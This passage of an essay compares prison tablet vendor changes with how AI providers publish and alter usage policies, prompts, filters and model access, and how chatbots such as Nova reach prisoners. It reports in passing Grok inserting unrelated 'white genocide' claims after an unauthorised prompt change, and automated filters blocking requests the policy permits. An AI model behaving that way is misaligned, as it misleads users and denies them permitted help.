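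At the California Institution for Women, the first prison to switch, people found that messages cost more than the promised 3 cents. Securus seemed to be charging by the number of characters, which it had not disclosed. After prisoners and advocates complained and CalMatters asked about the fees, Securus began charging the contract price and gave every person at the prison a $10 credit. People outside the negotiations could win this argument because the contract set a definite price that they could compare with their bills. The participants in the Washington interviews had no such text to cite when staff rejected a message.

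### Missouri

Missouri may be next. *Why Missouri's Switch in Prison Tablet Companies Worries Users* (Scott, 2026) reports that the state's corrections department was negotiating a switch from Securus to ViaPath in November 2026. A spokesperson expected most media except games to transfer, but could not say "with any certainty" which items would transfer or which ones people could save on a flash drive. Prisoners did not know when the switch would happen or where the money in their accounts would go.

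Antwann Johnson, who is in a Missouri prison, told Scott that people there use games as therapy and to escape for a few hours from what goes on around them. Jessica Groza had about 60 games and 360 songs, and worried most about pictures of relatives who had died. The contract is not final, so Missouri can still settle these questions before anyone hands in a tablet.

### Whether people had to lose their files

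Departments often blame copyright. Before Wisconsin changed tablets in 2023, an official told prisoners that licensing problems prevented the transfer and were outside the control of the department and the vendor. Robert Huber, a prisoner who is suing over the loss, points out that the old and new suppliers had the same parent company. The Appeal quotes the old tablet's order form, which promised music buyers that "you'll always own it!"

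Licensing could be an obstacle to transferring songs and games, but it is much harder to see how it applies to a photograph that a prisoner's sister took. Ohio also moved from JPay to ViaPath in 2023, and its department announced that people had kept their messages, music and photographs and lost only their games. Price, who cites the announcement, wasn't sure how well the transfer worked in practice. Even so, the announcement suggests that the two companies involved in most of these switches can transfer files when a department insists.

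Florida's dispute suggests that departments may give other things priority over preserving prisoners' purchases. Around 11,000 prisoners there lost music they had bought when the state replaced one vendor, Keefe, with JPay. Court documents showed that the department at first intended to let people keep their songs, but during negotiations it instead sought benefits such as new computers and iPads for officials. It then offered each person $10, although the average prisoner had spent about $500. In a 2020 settlement, the department agreed to credits equal to what people had paid. Several prisoners sued again in 2023, this time against JPay, because their purchases were missing from another round of new tablets.

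Idaho took a cheaper approach, planning to let people keep their old JPay tablets until they stopped working. In its fifth memo, the Idaho Department of Correction explained how to save music to the tablet and suggested asking relatives to resend important pictures and messages once the new system was running. This advice is practical, but it can't recover a message from someone who has died. Groza, Shoemaker and others were most distressed about losing those messages and pictures, which only a transfer or keeping the old tablet would have preserved.

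### What tablets improve

Tablets also ease a shortage of phones that had led to violence. Before Virginia's Lawrenceville prison got tablets, 90 men shared six pay phones and sometimes fought over them, according to WVTF. C. Webb, a California prisoner, told CalMatters of seeing stabbings over phone time in a building with four phones for as many as 200 people. In Washington, The Herald reported that there was trouble moving old accounts to Securus, but that prisoners were communicating more with their families.

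*Tablets behind bars* (2026) attempts to measure the effect of tablets on safety, using monthly records from 12 Washington prisons between January 2019 and March 2023. Because the prisons introduced tablets at different times, the study can use a method called difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in misconduct at a prison after tablets arrive and subtracts the change over the same months at prisons without them. If monthly infractions fell by ten at the prison with tablets and by four at the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of six.

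The prisons introduced tablets at different times, so a simple analysis may compare prisons getting tablets with prisons that already have them. This distorts the result if the effect of tablets grows or fades over time. To avoid this, the study uses an estimator devised by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna, which calculates a separate effect for each group of prisons that started together and then averages them. With only 12 prisons, ordinary calculations can also make results look more certain than they are, so the study uses a resampling method called the wild cluster bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty.

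All four estimates pointed to less misconduct after tablets arrived:

| Type of misconduct | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All infractions | −19.5% |
| Serious infractions | −52.6% |
| Drug incidents | −32.3% |
| Cellphone violations | −67.6% |

None of these results was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. The four results also overlap, since a serious infraction presumably counts towards the total as well. The fall in cellphone violations is at least easy to explain, because a person with a legal way to call home has less need of a smuggled phone. Misconduct followed similar trends across the prisons before the tablets arrived, which supports the comparison. However, the data cover the pandemic, and the method removes its effects only if they were similar across the prisons.

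*Tablets behind bars* concludes that tablets do not compromise safety in the short term. That is a little too strong, because a study this small could miss a modest increase in misconduct as easily as a decrease. The follow-up was also short. The Washington State Department of Corrections says Securus's services started at all its prisons in March 2023, the last month in the data.

The study compares prisons with and without tablets, so it does not measure the effect of changing the rules or the vendor. But if tablets do reduce violence and smuggling, a switch that leaves people without working devices could make a prison less safe for staff as well as prisoners.

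## How AI providers publish and change their restrictions

AI providers publish their written rules much better than prison tablet vendors do. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave about a month's notice of their latest usage policies, and both link to the previous versions. But a provider can also restrict a model through its terms of service, special contracts, hidden instructions, training, automatic filters and decisions about which models to keep running. Users can usually learn much less about these than about the usage policy, and some can change overnight.

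### Usage policies

The current usage policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026. The web page for Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) shows the effective date at the top, beside links to the previous version and a PDF copy. Older versions stay online. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for instance, now has a notice that a newer version has replaced it and a link to the version before it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the policy has had five versions: one in September 2023, two in June 2024, one in September 2025 and one in November 2026.

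Anthropic announced its last two usage policy changes about a month before they took effect. *Usage policy update* (2025) appeared on 15 August 2025, 31 days ahead, and *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October, 35 days ahead.

Anthropic gave reasons in both announcements. In 2025 it added rules against breaking into computer systems, because models that can act on their own could help attackers work at a larger scale. It also relaxed a broad ban on political content after users complained that the ban hindered policy research and civic education. It rewrote its rules on law enforcement too, but said this did not change what was allowed. In 2026 it cited misuse it had observed, such as government propaganda offices using Claude to run fake news sites.

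The old texts are public, so anyone can trace how a single rule has changed. In June 2024 Anthropic prohibited users from promoting any political candidate, party, issue or position. From September 2025 it prohibited political uses only if they were deceptive or disruptive, or targeted voters. Rijo reports that in November 2026 Anthropic also dropped the blanket ban on personalised targeting.

However, readers have to find the differences themselves, and a provider's summary may understate them. Anthropic described most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. Rijo compared the old and new texts for a marketing trade site and found some changes that went beyond clarification. Anthropic used to say it might suspend or close an account if it learned that the user had broken the policy, and now says it may do so if it suspects that the user has. But it also added two milder responses, a warning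 and a limit on use.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a change log with 14 entries, the first from February 2021. OpenAI changed its policies nine times in 2021 and 2022 but only five times in the four years since. It posted the latest text on 21 October 2026, and the text took effect 30 days later. Users can fill in a form to hear about future updates, and can appeal if they think OpenAI has enforced the policy against them by mistake.

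The log entries are a few sentences at most, and they can leave out the most important change. In the January 2024 entry, OpenAI mentioned only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services. That month, The Intercept reported that the company had also removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses.

OpenAI also dates the entries inconsistently. The 2026 entry has the date of publication, but the October 2025 entry has the date the policy took effect. OpenAI had posted the 2025 policy at least 26 days before then, so someone relying on the log might wrongly conclude that it arrived without warning. Databricks, a data company, keeps a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), printed on 3 October, on its documentation site.

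OpenAI explains its changes more briefly than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists four changes and gives them one general purpose, to avoid excessive restrictions while strengthening protections. The policy gives a fuller reason for one rule, the ban on using OpenAI's models to train competing ones. OpenAI argues that such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The company also has an obvious commercial interest in that rule.

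### What the Transparency Index measured

In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type of restrictions varied widely by developer, so a deployer that changed provider could face quite different rules. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies.

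A year later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then dispute the results.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed the test. They wrote 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch, kept only nine unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the project, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Some of the decline was real, since a few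 companies stopped disclosing facts they had previously made public, but the averages can't show how much.

The Index's five indicators for acceptable use policies cover whether a company discloses who may use its model, what uses it allows, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and how its rules differ between regions. All 13 companies passed the first two, so each company's total shows how many of the other three it passed. Meta scored 40%, so it passed only the first two and did not disclose how it enforces its policy or how often. Google passed two of the remaining three, so it must have disclosed at least one of those enforcement details. OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, each passed only one of the three.

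| Company | Acceptable use policy score | Enforcement process and frequency | Model change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | Both disclosed | Yes |
| Google | 80% | At least one disclosed | Yes |
| OpenAI | 60% | At most one disclosed | Yes |
| xAI | 60% | At most one disclosed | Yes |
| Meta | 40% | Neither disclosed | Yes |

For Stanford CRFM (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own reports, while the researchers compiled those for Anthropic and xAI from public information. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so Anthropic's full marks here are unlikely to come from flattering self-reporting. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, but according to the paper, the team had finalised the scores by then.

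The "change log" column refers to a record of changes to the model. A company can keep a good one while overwriting its usage policy without recording the change. No indicator covers advance notice of a policy change or access to earlier policies, the second and third of the five tests, so a company could score 100% on its acceptable use policy and still change it without telling anyone. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier indicators on whether a company justifies its enforcement decisions and allows appeals.

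All five companies publish what they allow and prohibit, so they pass the first test, at least for a reader with internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI also do fairly well on notice and access to old texts. Meta attaches a separate policy to each major release of its Llama models, which people can download and run themselves, so a developer who keeps using an older Llama can keep reading the policy that came with it. The Index gives no basis for ranking Google or xAI on notice or old texts.

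Anthropic gives the fullest reasons for its changes and discloses the most about enforcement. This includes reports, required by European law, on enforcement actions and complaints for some features of Claude.ai. Such figures can show how often a company acts, but outsiders would need details of individual cases to judge whether it applied the policy correctly.

### Terms of service and the promise of notice

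Anthropic has recently given a month's notice, but it has not promised this to individual users. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to change or end its services, or one person's access to them, "at any time without notice to you". The company can revise the terms by posting new ones on its website. Continuing to use the service counts as agreeing to the new terms, so anyone who objects must stop using it.

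This is very close to what Securus wrote for its customers around 2016. A Claude subscriber is in a better position than a prisoner, because they can read the website and cancel. Anthropic also says it will try to give reasonable notice before it stops offering a service, except in urgent cases such as abuse or a security problem. Its firmest promise is to tell subscribers at least 30 days before raising their fees.

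Anthropic gives schools more notice. Under its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, changes take effect 30 days after Anthropic posts them or notifies the customer, unless a change in the law requires them sooner, and they do not apply retroactively. The usage policy is part of these terms, so a school could argue that the 30 days also apply to changes in that policy, though Anthropic does not state this explicitly. Anthropic can still suspend a school that it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice when it does.

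The customer under these terms is the school or an individual teacher. When a school signs, the provider promises to notify the school, and staff depend on someone there to tell them. Securus's business terms similarly entitle the prison, but not the prisoner, to notice of some software changes.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models have to watch several documents. OpenAI's *Business Terms* incorporate the usage policies along with "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists further terms for advertising, financial services and the ChatGPT Wallet, among others. Anthropic has a similar collection, and on its list of legal documents it offers to email people when it updates the usage policy or the main commercial terms. The offer does not cover the consumer terms.

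### Exceptions for particular customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt its published restrictions to their mission and legal powers. It may do this if it judges that the contract and its safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. The June 2024 version already included this exception in the same words.

OpenAI can make "case-by-case exceptions" for specific partners. It considers who the partner is, what they want to do and what safeguards they will use, and each exception covers only the approved partner and use. Customers also need OpenAI's review and approval for any use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement. OpenAI requires those customers to follow published principles, which forbid using its tools for mass domestic surveillance.

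Anyone can therefore learn that these exceptions exist and roughly how the companies decide on them, but neither policy names the customers who have one or lists the rules that each company has relaxed. Wan and colleagues looked for a similar disclosure in 2025 and found that only Amazon and IBM reported both that they give outside groups special access and the approximate numbers for universities, companies, charities and governments.

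A provider may have good reasons to keep a customer's name secret, especially if the customer is an intelligence agency, but it could probably still publish the number of exceptions and the rules they affect.

Google and Meta have made exceptions more publicly. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, allows exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In November 2024, Meta announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its acceptable use policy prohibited military applications.

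Providers have also set up programmes that qualified customers can apply to join. Anthropic has one for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, and it adjusts safeguards for accepted applicants. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a similar programme from August, with two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. These programmes are fairer than private exceptions in one respect, because a small security firm can find out that looser restrictions are available and ask for them.

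A very large customer can also press a provider to change its rules. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry from an automated tracker of company policies, describes a dispute from February. Anthropic had refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The tracker recorded this as a modified usage policy affecting all users. But Anthropic's version history has no new text between September 2025 and November 2026, so the entry seems to mistake a dispute over the policy for a change to it. The published text helped the public see that Anthropic had not given way.

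### System prompts and trained behaviour

A system prompt is the set of hidden instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation. The company can use it to tell the model not to discuss a subject, for example, and can change it in minutes without retraining the model.

The Index has four indicators for how companies want their models to behave. One is whether the company has published the default system prompt for at least one product. Anthropic passed all four. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI each passed three, and it is not clear from the totals which one each missed.

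xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub in May 2025. Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. GitHub stores every revision with its date, so readers can see exactly which words changed. That is better version control than either Anthropic or OpenAI provides for its usage policy, and it comes from a company that scored only 14 out of 100 in the Index overall. It works only if xAI posts the prompts that it actually uses, and promptly. Deployers also write system prompts for their own products, and they can keep those private.

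OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is probably the most detailed public account of how a model should behave. Unlike the usage policy, it covers the model's own conduct, including which requests it should refuse and how it should handle sensitive subjects. OpenAI puts each release on its own dated page, so anyone can compare the versions. Anthropic publishes a comparable document, which it calls a constitution.

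These documents describe how the developers want their models to behave. Training is imprecise, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. A user who gets an unexpected refusal can check whether OpenAI intended it, but can't assume the model behaves as described.

A provider can also change a policy's wording without changing how its model behaves. After OpenAI's October 2025 update, some people believed that ChatGPT would stop answering legal and medical questions. remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes a denial from Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's health work: "Model behavior remains unchanged." The current policy is clearer. It restricts people who build or offer AI tools that give others advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. This restriction does not cover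 a person who asks ChatGPT about a rash.

### Filters, routing and retirement

Since November, Anthropic has told users that being blocked by one of its automatic filters "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". This is helpful to worried users, but Anthropic is also admitting that the filters block some requests the policy permits, so its restrictions are stricter in practice than in the written policy. Some of this is unavoidable, since a filter that never blocked a harmless request would probably let many dangerous ones through.

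A provider can introduce a technical block at any time, with or without a new policy. On 9 January 2026, according to the anonymous developers' blog aihackers, Anthropic began blocking third-party tools that posed as its own coding program, Claude Code, and many unofficial tools stopped working. Anthropic's consumer terms already prohibited most automated access, so the block may only have enforced an existing rule. The usage policy did not change until November, when the new text prohibited providing access to Claude through services that "misrepresent the product or client being used".

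OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations in September 2025 is the clearest example of a change that no usage policy recorded. Routing means that software chooses which model answers a message. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering, regardless of which model the person had selected.

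Later that month, people who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. After complaints, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, wrote on X on 27 September that the company was testing the system. Turley said that the system switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT.

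OpenAI did give a general warning and a serious reason. Lawsuits and news reports had described people in crisis confiding in chatbots, and few would want a company to wait a month before responding better to someone at risk of suicide. But the announcement had no start date and no clear explanation of what counted as sensitive. Users who missed it had to notice the difference themselves and know to ask. OpenAI could have labelled each switched reply without revealing what had triggered the switch. Its usage policy change log has no entry for September 2025, understandably, because the product had changed but the rules for users had not.

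Retiring a model is a more drastic change because it removes that model's mix of abilities, habits and refusals all at once. OpenAI lists upcoming retirements on a web page for businesses that connect to its models through their own software. Anthropic promises customers who connect this way at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. People who use the chatbots directly have had less protection. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI removed several older models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5.

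Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published procedures for numbering and retiring their models, but Meta and xAI had not. The lack of a procedure matters less for Meta's Llama, because developers who have downloaded the model can keep running it after Meta stops supporting it.

### How much of this a versioned policy captures

A versioned usage policy most helps people whose accounts a provider has closed or threatened to close. They can look up the text in force at the time, see whether it covered what they did, and quote it in an appeal. It also helps businesses planning a product, which need to know months ahead whether a use will be allowed.

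The policy is much less useful to someone whose chatbot began refusing a question this week. The cause could be in any of the other layers, or with the deployer, even if the usage policy stayed the same. To explain the refusal, a provider would need dated records for those layers too, and would still have to withhold some details for safety. The Model Spec and Grok's published prompts are partial examples of such records, but neither covers filters or routing in enough detail for a user to learn what happened to a particular message.

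People who reach a model through another company's product can be bound by a public, dated and archived policy without any way of knowing that it applies to them. Anthropic's policy covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude". The company that runs the product must tell these users they are talking to an AI, but it does not have to name Anthropic or Claude.

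## AI chatbots that reach users through prison phones and tablets

When a prisoner uses an AI chatbot over a prison phone or tablet, both the AI provider's usage policy and the prison's rules apply. Services that offer this are new and fairly small, but prisoners were already getting answers from chatbots without them. Filter's *AI Chatbots Bring Unexpected Business Boom to Jailhouse Lawyers* (2026) describes how people at a Tennessee prison use smuggled phones or relatives' help to check details of their cases with ChatGPT and similar programs. Most people in prison can't afford an ordinary lawyer, and these prisoners take the answers to a jailhouse lawyer, a fellow prisoner who has learned to draft and file legal papers. One jailhouse lawyer had eight such visitors in a week.

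Some organisations now want to bring AI into prisons openly. The Televerde Foundation plans a digital literacy programme and an AI resource centre in Indiana prisons, according to Perry (2026) in *New program will teach women in Indiana prisons how to use AI*.

### Nova

CJ Jones, a technology analyst, built a chatbot called Nova for his father, who has been in prison since Jones was a year old and is now in Missouri. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here's Why I Built an AI Chatbot*, Jones recalls that his father used to call and ask him to look things up, often the progress of a bill. Jones began putting the questions into ChatGPT and reading back the answers, and came to feel that he was "just a pipe". So he set up the chatbot as a contact in Securus's messaging system, where his father could write to it as he would to a relative and get an automated reply. His father first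 tried it in 2024 and told his friends about it. Jones has since turned it into a for-profit company, Beyond Bars AI.

Nova works as a contact and a phone number, so Jones did not need Securus to install an app on the tablet. That may be why an outsider could build it, since vendors' contracts can keep competitors' software out. For example, a contract with Fort Bend County, Texas (2025) makes Securus the "sole and exclusive provider" of the communications and prisoner apps it names. Missouri's terms may differ.

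Jeshua Noel, incarcerated at Farmington Correctional Center in Missouri, tested the phone line for the Prison Journalism Project in June 2026. A caller gives a name, a state and a prison identification number, and gets an account with ten free minutes a month. The line doesn't accept collect calls, so callers also use their own phone minutes. Someone outside can sponsor an account for $25 a month or $250 a year, which buys 60 minutes of conversation a month, unlimited messages and a "family dashboard". Neither Noel nor Jones explains what a sponsor can see on the dashboard.

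Noel's roommate, who was about to go home, used Nova to research jobs and living costs in Kansas City. Noel asked for personal advice and found it generic but helpful. Noel also valued being able to talk without wondering which other prisoners would hear about it. Then Noel asked about bankruptcy, and the ten minutes ran out while Nova was mid-sentence.

The terms have already changed at least once. Byron, a Missouri prisoner, wrote the blog post *Missouri Prison Tech* (2025) in November 2025, when the phone line had just opened. Byron understood that the voice service would be free until the end of the year, apart from the usual 5 cents a minute for the call, and thought of calling every Saturday until then. By June the free allowance was ten minutes a month, enough for one such call. Neither writer mentions how the company announced the change.

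Nova has at least one competitor, Outmate AI, which offers families a similar companion that a prisoner can email through approved prison systems (*Ai email support for the incarcerated*).

### ViaChat

ViaPath built its own chatbot, a free career guide called ViaChat, and launched it on 17 February 2026 after a pilot at the Laurel County Correctional Center, a jail in Kentucky. ViaChat asks about a person's hobbies, education and past jobs and suggests careers. Antonio Sadler, a ViaPath project manager who has been incarcerated, helped design it and said he wanted to address the difficulty he had faced finding work after release.

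ViaPath told the press that the jail's 640 residents had held about 1,000 ViaChat sessions a day since September 2025, according to BriefGlance's *AI for a Second Chance* (2026). BriefGlance's *ViaPath Launches AI Chatbot for Incarcerated Career Guidance* (2026) gives the average session length as eight minutes. That comes to about 133 hours a day, or more than 12 minutes per resident. If the figures are right, people clearly wanted to use ViaChat. But the figures come from the company, and they don't show how many different people used it or whether it helped anyone find a job. Jamie Mosley, the head of the jail, said ViaChat gave residents a constructive outlet without adding to the staff's work.

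ViaChat starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, which ViaPath presents as a safeguard, but the company logs the sessions for "quality assurance and ongoing improvement". If ViaChat stopped answering some kind of question, ViaPath could compare the old and new answers in its logs, but a prisoner who had not saved the old answers would have to remember them.

ViaPath deploys the chatbot and supplies the tablets, so it could announce a change on the screen where people use the chatbot. BriefGlance does not name the model behind ViaChat, so prisoners may still not know which AI provider's rules apply to them. ViaPath also plans to explore similar services for juveniles.

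### Who can restrict Nova

Prisoners reach Nova through more organisations. Any of these can restrict the service, and most have no direct duty to tell the prisoner when they do.

| Who | What they can change | Whom they have to tell | Would the prisoner hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Usage policy, trained behaviour, filters, which models remain available | Its customer, Beyond Bars AI, for some changes | Only if Beyond Bars AI passes it on |
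| Beyond Bars AI | Nova's instructions, its underlying model, prices and free minutes | Depends on its terms with users and sponsors | Yes, if the company uses Nova to announce it |
| Securus | The messaging and phone services, and its terms for using them | Mainly the corrections department | Not from a notice on a website |
| Missouri Department of Corrections | Message rules and the choice of vendor | Depends on how it makes the change | Probably, for a large change to the tablets |
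| Prison staff | Whether a message arrives, and whether a person may use the system | The sender of a rejected message | Not reliably, if Nova sent the message |
| Prisoner | Their own use of Nova | Nobody | Does not apply |

The model provider is the hardest to identify. Jones does not name the model Nova runs on, and neither do Noel and Byron. Jones used ChatGPT to answer his father's early questions, but that doesn't show which model Nova uses now. So a prisoner can't tell which usage policy to read, even if a relative is willing to print and mail it.

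Beyond Bars AI has the easiest way to reach Nova's users. During Noel's call, Nova announced when five minutes remained and again at two minutes. The company could presumably have Nova announce a new restriction at the start of a call, which would take a few seconds of the caller's time.

Securus can change the service that carries Nova, but it leaves many decisions to prisons. In its advertising, Securus tells prisons that staff can control who uses its messaging system and what they may send and receive. So staff could presumably block Nova as a contact without consulting Beyond Bars AI or the model provider.

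Staff can also stop a single answer. *Electronic Messaging*, a guide for families from the Missouri Department of Corrections, says that all messages are subject to review and that the sender of a rejected message gets a notice in their inbox but no refund. The guide lists tattoo patterns and song lyrics with a parental advisory among the things that staff will reject or may censor, and says the list is incomplete. If a prisoner asks Nova for song lyrics and staff reject the reply, the notice goes to Nova's account, which is run by software. The guide doesn't say that the prisoner will get a notice too, though it allows prisoners to appeal through the grievance process. Unless Beyond Bars AI has programmed Nova to recognise rejections and report them, the prisoner may conclude that the chatbot is broken.

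The guide also warns that staff may delay or censor messages in foreign languages if nobody is available to interpret them. A prisoner might therefore wait days to read a Spanish reply that a chatbot can write in seconds.

Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* reports that Securus has been testing a model that scans prisoners' calls for signs of crime and flags conversations for people to review. The model can also analyse texts and emails. Securus would not disclose where it was running the test, so Nova's users can't know whether it covers them.

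A single prison can also cut off tablet calls entirely. Thompson writes in *Kentucky Department of Corrections Restricts Tablet Access* that Kentucky has no overriding statewide tablet policy. The Lee Adjustment Center, a prison there, disabled the phone apps on its tablets, and the apps disappeared from the screen. Kentucky prisons cited security concerns arising from staff shortages. If a Missouri prison did the same, people would see at once that the phone app was gone, but they might not learn why or for how long. They would need another phone to call Nova.

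### A hypothetical limit on legal answers

Hypothetically, Nova's model provider could decide that its model should still explain legal terms and court procedures but no longer assess individual cases. OpenAI already limits tools that give advice requiring a licence, so a change like this is possible. The change would matter to Nova's users, because Noel lists legal work among its uses and first saw Nova advertised in the prison's law library.

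If the provider writes the restriction into its usage policy, it might email its business customers a month ahead. If it only retrains the model or adjusts a filter, Beyond Bars AI may have to work out what happened from its users' complaints. Beyond Bars AI could then accept the restriction or move Nova to another provider's model that still answers such questions. Prisoners might welcome the move, but Nova could start refusing other requests, and they would not know why.

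Securus and the corrections department don't buy the model, so the provider has no reason to contact them. The advertisement in the law library could stay up for months after the chatbot began offering less legal help.

A prisoner would probably discover the restriction by asking a question. If it took two minutes to describe the case before Nova declined to assess it, the call would have cost 10 cents and used a fifth of the month's free minutes. A general answer that sounded complete would be worse than an outright refusal, because the prisoner might not realise that Nova no longer took account of the details of the case. Someone outside could ask another chatbot in a minute, but a prisoner would have to find a relative or a jailhouse lawyer, perhaps with a court deadline approaching.

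The restriction might be sensible. Jones acknowledges that Nova can give false information and stresses that nobody should rely on it for legal advice. A confident wrong answer could damage someone's case more than a refusal would. But that risk is no reason to keep quiet about the restriction. The provider could give a few weeks' warning without revealing anything about how its filters work, and people could use that time to finish what they were working on or arrange other help.

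### Missouri's move from Securus to ViaPath

Missouri's planned change of vendor could affect Nova much more, and it would come from the corrections department rather than the model provider. Nova works in any prison that uses Securus's messaging and phone systems, but the switch Scott reported would replace those systems in Missouri. People in prison there could lose Nova as well as their songs and photographs.

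The Missouri Department of Corrections has found it hard to leave Securus quickly. In a procurement notice, it proposed extending the tablet contract by a year while it sought bids for a new communications contract that would include tablets. It explained that only Securus's system was fully integrated with the network, kiosks and accounts already in its prisons. So the department was partly dependent on Securus too, although it could at least set the timetable and invite other companies to bid.

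Nobody has said publicly whether Nova will remain available after the change. Beyond Bars AI would probably need a new messaging account with ViaPath, and perhaps approval from the department. The phone number might keep working if ViaPath's lines allow calls to it. In August 2025, ViaPath announced an automated moderation tool for overseeing communication in prisons (ViaPath, 2025). If Missouri buys it, the tool could screen Nova's answers under settings that Beyond Bars AI has never seen.

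ViaPath might also prefer people to use ViaChat. There is no sign that it would block a competitor, and ViaChat concentrates on careers while Nova answers questions about almost anything. If the new contract included ViaChat, a free career guide might help someone preparing for release more than ten minutes of Nova a month would, but it probably wouldn't for someone working on an appeal.

If Nova stopped working six months into a $250 annual sponsorship, the family sponsoring the account would lose half its payment unless Beyond Bars AI gave a refund.

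The department has ways to tell people about the switch. In its *Family and Friends Newsletter* (2022), the Missouri Department of Corrections told families that it would move from JPay to Unity, a newer Securus platform, later that year. It could use the newsletter again, or send prisoners weekly memos as Idaho did. But officials writing about new tablets would probably focus on the services they had bought, and might not think to mention a chatbot that another company runs through an ordinary messaging account. A pass-through duty would not clearly help either, because it covers changes made by the company above the deployer, and here the department is changing the vendor.

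Beyond Bars AI knows who its users are, but it is not a party to the state's contract and may have to follow the negotiations in the news. It would need to warn users before the changeover, because the Securus accounts it uses to reach them might not work afterwards.

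## How far the comparison holds for AI users who cannot easily leave

A vendor, a corrections department and a software company can each cut off Nova's users, but few other AI users are in that position. Most others can cancel a subscription and open a rival's website within minutes. The comparison with prison tablets is useful only if some other AI users also lack a practical way to leave, and if this affects how companies treat them.

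### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what makes a declining firm or institution recover. Its customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit costs the supplier money without showing what went wrong. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but a supplier can ignore complaints more easily than falling revenue. The two therefore work best together, because a complaint from someone who could leave is also a warning. Loyalty, Hirschman's third term, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and gives the supplier time to respond.

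One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it. He argued that the competition made matters worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most forceful critics. The lost fares put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses. Something similar could happen with AI. Programmers and software companies can often move to another model or run an open one themselves. If they leave after a bad change, the people who stay because a school or clinic chose the product lose their most effective allies.

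When users can't easily leave and their complaints carry little weight, a supplier learns little from them and loses little by ignoring them. It may still treat them well, but only out of goodwill or under pressure from outsiders. Prisoners in California received their credits for overpriced messages through such pressure, whereas prisoners in Tennessee who relied on the department's own grievance procedure got nothing.

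### Who can leave, and at what cost

AI users range from people with no alternative to people who can switch in minutes. The table ranks them roughly by how easily they can switch, with prisoners for comparison.

| User | Can they switch? | What switching would cost | Who can act on a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | No | Contact with family, where there is no other channel | The department that chose the vendor |
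| Benefit claimant using an agency's AI system | Only if the agency offers another route | Delay, or the benefit itself | The agency, or an appeal body |
| Pupil on a school-issued tool | Not for work that requires it | Marks and time | Teachers, parents, the school |
| Patient using a clinic's chatbot | Sometimes, by phoning or changing clinic | Delay and continuity of care | The clinic |
| Minor on a companion app | Usually, to another app | A relationship they may rely on | The company, perhaps through a parent |
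| Adult attached to a companion | Yes | The same | The company |
| Ordinary subscriber | Yes | Saved chats and familiar habits | The company, which wants the next payment |

A person's place on this list can change with their circumstances. A pupil whose only computer belongs to the school may not be able to ask another chatbot after school, as a pupil with a phone can. A claimant who can phone an official is much freer than one whose office has closed its phone line.

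Being unable to leave is different from being harmed by leaving. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married parent who had spent more and more time role-playing as a prince with an AI knight, and decided to uninstall the app. Nobody stopped them, but they felt empty and "broken" afterwards. Leaving may still have been the right decision.

Someone who can't leave needs a warning, a way to object and, if possible, an alternative, while someone who would be harmed by leaving may benefit more from a copy of their conversations or a gradual ending. Both can be captive users, though the term fits an adult who is attached to an AI less clearly than it fits a prisoner.

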